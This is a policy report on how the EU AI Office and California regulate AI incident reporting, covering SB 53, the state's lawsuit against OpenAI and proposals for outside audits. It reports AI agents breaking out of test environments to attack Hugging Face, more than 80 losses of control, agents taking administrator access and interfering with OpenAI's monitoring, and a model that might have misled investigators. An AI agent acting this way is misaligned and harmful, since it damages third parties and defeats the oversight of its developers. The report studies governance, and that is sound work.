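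On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. She told them about loss-of-control incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as organisations that evaluate models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That is probably an overstatement, since the following month Virkkunen described an investigation as a possible later step.

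### Reports without an overall picture

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon about the questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had answered the August letters and that officials were studying the replies.

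She confirmed that the companies had sent incident reports, but said the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Her account may be consistent with the July statement that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed Brussels before the public, since that statement concerned particular incidents and in November she was also talking about other companies. An authority that learns of cases from newspapers cannot assume that its files are complete, but this does not show that a developer deliberately concealed an incident. The developer may not have noticed it, considered it too minor to report, or believed that the Act did not apply.

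The threat of fines alone will not produce complete reports if developers do not always know what their agents have done. Developers also need records of the agents' actions, and staff or software to examine them. A developer could keep a complete record of a break-in and still fail to report it because nobody read the log. The AI Office could test for this by requesting the complete logs for a sample of past agent runs and looking for unreported incidents. It would have to choose the runs itself and use evidence from outside the company to check that the list of runs was complete.

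The targets of attacks may also have evidence. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company may have its own log of the intrusion, just as a client may still have a text message that a broker failed to keep. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information only from model developers, so it would have to ask victims to cooperate, and they could not report intrusions they had missed.

No formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act appear to have become public by early December 2026. The questions were only a month old by then, so the lack of proceedings is not yet evidence of reluctance. The Commission has acted more forcefully under the Digital Services Act, opening a formal investigation of the social network X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images from X's Grok tool appeared on the platform.

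### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Developers may have had no legal duty to report some of the incidents. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing.

The Act's wording gives them considerable support. According to the definitions accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a company becomes a "provider" when it develops a model and places it on the market, that is, makes it available in the EU for the first time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

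A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes practical sense, because the victim of an attack suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Act's text. A company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to customers, and an agent can break into a stranger's server without anyone having supplied the model.

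The Commission could point out that the Act imposes some duties before release, since the duty to notify it of very large models can begin before training is complete. A developer could reply that it gives notice because it plans to sell the model, and that this does not make every test subject to the incident rules.

The Commission has a stronger case if the model had already been released when the test went wrong. The exclusion covers research before release, so a developer's duties for a released model presumably continue when it tests the model again. Whether the Act covers an incident could therefore depend on which model was involved, which the AI Office asked about in November.

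Even if the Commission's interpretation is correct, the duty would begin only once an unreleased model had escaped. A developer that stopped an agent halfway through an escape would not have to report it, although other developers could learn from the near miss. If a developer challenges a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the interpretation is correct. Until then, developers can argue that any reports about unreleased models are voluntary.

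### Staff, advisers and informants

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With about ten companies in the most advanced group, that would be up to 16 people per company, a far better ratio than New York's consumer agency or the FDA could achieve. The harder task is probably hiring people who can test a frontier model and recognise a misleading answer. Virkkunen said that evaluating these models was getting harder and took talent, expertise and time.

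Under the Omnibus, the office now also supervises many AI systems that run on their developer's own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The preamble states that the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

The office gets outside expertise from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as lead scientific adviser, and from a scientific panel of 60 members. When the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to demand it, so the panel could start an inquiry that officials had missed.

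Member states insisted on national quotas for the panel. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that every EU country was to have at least one expert, and that 80 percent of the members had to come from the EU or four associated countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, feared that this would exclude better-qualified people. He wrote before the Commission chose the members, who include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. The quotas still leave only 12 places for experts from other countries, including the United States and Britain, where many people with experience of frontier models work.

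The AI Office has also opened three channels for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Members of the public can report AI systems that the office supervises, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can report violations securely. The last channel will probably help most in finding undeclared incidents, because employees may be the only people who know about them. A company attacked by an AI agent may be unable to use any of the channels if it doesn't work with the developer or build on its model, and the agent wasn't part of a system that the office supervises.

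National authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems, including checking their logs. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025, but that autumn only seven of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to To Thema Online's *Τι γίνεται αν «χαλάσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;*. The number has probably risen since, but in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding governments to designate authorities and give them enough resources. The postponement gives the authorities until December 2027 to hire people who can read the logs and decide what a useful log should contain.

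## California's incident reports and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, had been in force since January, but it did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. The law's reporting duty is not limited to models on the market, so California has less reason than the EU to argue about whether unreleased models are covered. But with one narrow exception, developers have to report an incident only if somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. In November, the state sued OpenAI anyway, under more general laws.

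### What developers must publish and send

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets these duties:

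| What the developer must produce | Who must do it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All, with more detail from large developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
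| Report of a critical safety incident | All | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury from such an incident | All | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

The framework explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using a model inside the company. A developer must follow the framework it publishes. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

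Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical incident would break the law but would not owe this penalty.

SB 53 requires developers to keep very few records. A developer that removes secrets from a document before publishing it must keep the full information for five years, but the law does not require it to keep logs of what its agents do. American brokers must keep their business messages, so the SEC could fine them when messages were missing. California could not use SB 53 to fine a developer merely for having no log of an agent's actions, unless the developer had promised in its framework to keep one.

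### What counts as a critical safety incident

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

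A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

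The definition covers stolen weights and loss of control only if they cause death or injury, and it sets a very high bar for other harm. Only the deception category clearly applies when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and sold them to a foreign government, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was injured.

The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change what the developer must report.

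The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly may discover nothing and have nothing to report. A developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical incidents, but the statute sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

In the law's second month, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said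 OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

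The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous.

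The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the release appears to have become public since, so outsiders don't know whether the office accepted OpenAI's interpretation, found the case too weak or never investigated.

OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, and run the tests that decided whether it applied. New York employers have similar discretion over whether their hiring software needs an audit. But OpenAI had to publish its framework, so outsiders could compare it with the model's safety report and find a possible breach within days. They could not check incident reports this way, because those are exempt from California's public records law.

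The dispute also gives other developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer that promises less is less likely to breach its framework. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. A developer with a precise framework could therefore owe a penalty for an honest mistake, while a competitor with a vague one could argue that it never promised anything so specific.

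### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

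Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack is not known to have injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they did so by deceiving the company, whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, and whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

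State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader law, SB 1047, two years earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the narrower SB 53, which Wiener now regards as a mistake.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days after OpenAI. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these breakouts triggered the law. The public learned about them because the companies chose to disclose them, but Hugging Face already knew that it had been attacked and could have told the press itself, which makes this weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The self-reporting inequality predicts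 this, since a company has more reason to report a failure when others are likely to expose it.

### The case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on his allegations. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws.

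The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. He says the company removed safeguards from models while it experimented on them and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

The second is the law on public nuisances, which are harms that affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

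The state does not cite SB 53 on the complaint's title page or in its introduction, and press accounts mention only the two other laws. SB 53 could still support the case, because a breach of another statute can be an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If those policies included its published framework, the alleged failure would also breach SB 53.

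The state has a practical reason to use the more general laws. SB 53's enforcement section provides for penalties but not for court orders that would make a developer change how it tests models. Bonta wants such orders. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 explicitly preserves remedies under other laws, so the state did not have to choose between SB 53 and the more general laws.

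The penalties he seeks are small by comparison, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Had 80 critical incidents been reportable under SB 53, failing to report them could have cost up to $80 million. The court might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the penalties.

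### Eighty losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The state's descriptions of the cases vary. The complaint describes them as losses of control, but Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

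These descriptions could refer to very different events. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that copied medical records might each count as one loss of control. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than 80 in ten million.

The state alleges several serious cases besides Hugging Face. It says OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. IBTimes UK reports that the agents allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

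According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a developer's logs are complete.

### What OpenAI gave the state

Attorney General Bonta's office announced at the end of September that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued less than seven weeks later. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents in general terms, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's view that the known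 attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the July attack. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. He objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

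His objection has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta also had breakouts and the state has not sued them over these incidents. But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's attack was also the most prominent.

The dispute over the subpoena is harder to judge because the public has mainly the state's description of what OpenAI handed over. OpenAI could have had legitimate reasons to withhold some details, for example if they revealed a weakness that a victim had not yet fixed. Seven weeks is also a short time to negotiate and answer a large demand for documents. But OpenAI had evidently counted its losses of control, so it should have been able to provide at least a dated list with a sentence about each one.

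SB 53 would not have given the state such a list. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but not inspect a developer or demand its records. The Attorney General had to use his general subpoena power. Now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, but this could take many months. The European Commission, which is asking OpenAI about the same incidents, can fine a developer for an incomplete answer without going to court first.

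### Proposals to widen the duty and check the reports

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law. States have also passed or considered new ways to check developers.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's amendments to SB 53 | A proposal | Monitoring of models during training and evaluation |
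| California's SB 813 | The legislature passed it in August | State-certified organisations that can test frontier models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A framework similar to SB 53, with registration |
| Illinois's law | Audits begin in 2028 | A yearly audit |
| California's lawsuit | Awaiting a court decision | Orders that would bind only OpenAI |

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Constantin quotes the definition, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody was hurt, and a failed attempt that could have succeeded.

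The definition also covers only threats to third parties' information. The alleged takeover of OpenAI's own systems would not count unless it also threatened somebody else's information. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data would not count either. A broader rule could cover any agent that leaves its authorised environment or gains access it was not given. That would produce more reports, many of them trivial, but companies would not have to decide how serious an incident was before telling the state.

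Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI also published a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents, in which the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will disclose more than SB 53 requires, but it could withdraw the promise, and its competitors have no duty to copy it.

California's legislature took a different approach with SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying them. Certification could keep out testers who lack the necessary skills or independence, but it would not by itself make developers hire a tester or give the tester access to anything beyond the model they chose to provide. The July attack depended heavily on how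 OpenAI had built its testing environment, so a verifier that examined only the model could have missed the problem.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to register (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). A register would give officials a list of developers to inspect, as the clinical trials register gives the FDA a list of trials.

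Illinois's yearly audits would do more to check developers' claims, because an auditor can ask for evidence that the public never sees. But the audits will not begin until 2028, and an auditor who comes once a year has to rely on whatever records the developer has kept. Gujarat's experience, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, suggests that the results will also depend on who selects the auditors and who checks their work.

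Federal legislators are considering a similar proposal, which according to Reuters would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. A national law could cover developers in every state, but it might also replace the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Who pays for an outside investigation?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face from outside OpenAI. The Next Web reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. It took six days instead of the planned two. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

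People could hardly have done this reading in the time available, since at one minute per message it would have taken one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. But a version of the model that METR used had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a severe shortage of human time.

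There is no evidence that the free credits influenced METR's findings, and if METR had refused them, there might have been no inquiry. But the arrangement is weak because it depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI could decline to provide credits for an inquiry into a more embarrassing incident, or offer only enough for a superficial one. An investigator who hopes for access to the next case also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

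The companies concerned could afford such inquiries. An inquiry costing $400,000 would take 0.08 percent of the revenue of a developer with $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. Investigating all 80 of OpenAI's reported losses of control at that price would cost $32 million, but most of them probably involved fewer agents and would cost less. A state could charge every large developer a fee and let the regulator hire the investigators, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund. The developer under investigation would then have no say in the size of the budget.

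Even with public money, investigators would have to decide which model should read the logs. A competitor's model is less likely to protect OpenAI's agents, but using it might expose OpenAI's secrets to the competitor. Investigators could keep the logs private by running a model with publicly available weights on the state's own computers, though such a model might miss more. It would be sensible for people to read a random sample of the messages and compare their conclusions with the model's. If the model had overlooked half of the suspicious messages in the sample, investigators would know not to rely on its account of the rest.

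Investigators would need to compare OpenAI's logs with the records on Hugging Face's servers to find missing entries, no matter how much they spent on analysing the logs.

### The capacity of the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 gave California's Office of Emergency Services an unfamiliar job. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary from an online forum, says the law suddenly made the office an important governing body for frontier AI. The office must set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, keep the summaries secure, review every incident report from a developer, and publish a yearly overview. The statute assigns it no staff or money for this work.

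Reading the reports should not take many people. The federal government estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. If there were 15 large developers and each sent a summary every three months, the Office would receive 60 a year. The reports themselves can be brief, since the codified law on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, asks for only four things:

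- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

Checking a report would take much more expertise. An official who doubted a developer's description would first have to persuade the developer to share the agents' logs and the testing environment, and then understand them. The Office competes with the companies it oversees for people who can do this. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined the Office, while another co-author has gone to Anthropic and one of the study's advisers to OpenAI.

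The study defends SB 53's general approach, which it calls "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, and that the evidence it produces can guide later laws. They acknowledge that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Scott Singer, the study's lead writer, helped write the state report that first outlined the approach, so the study is not wholly independent.

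So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on verification. The Office depends on developers to decide what is reportable, and the Attorney General says that even a subpoena did not get him the details he wanted. The study's advice to prepare a way to sort incident reports by urgency is useful, but the Office will receive few reports while the definition excludes most incidents.

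The yearly overviews, with companies' names removed, are due to begin in January 2027. If the first one lists no critical incidents, developers may have complied fully, concealed incidents, or never noticed what their agents had done. The Office could make the overview more informative by inviting developers to report incidents below the threshold and publishing that number separately. It could then compare the total with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reportedly acknowledged.
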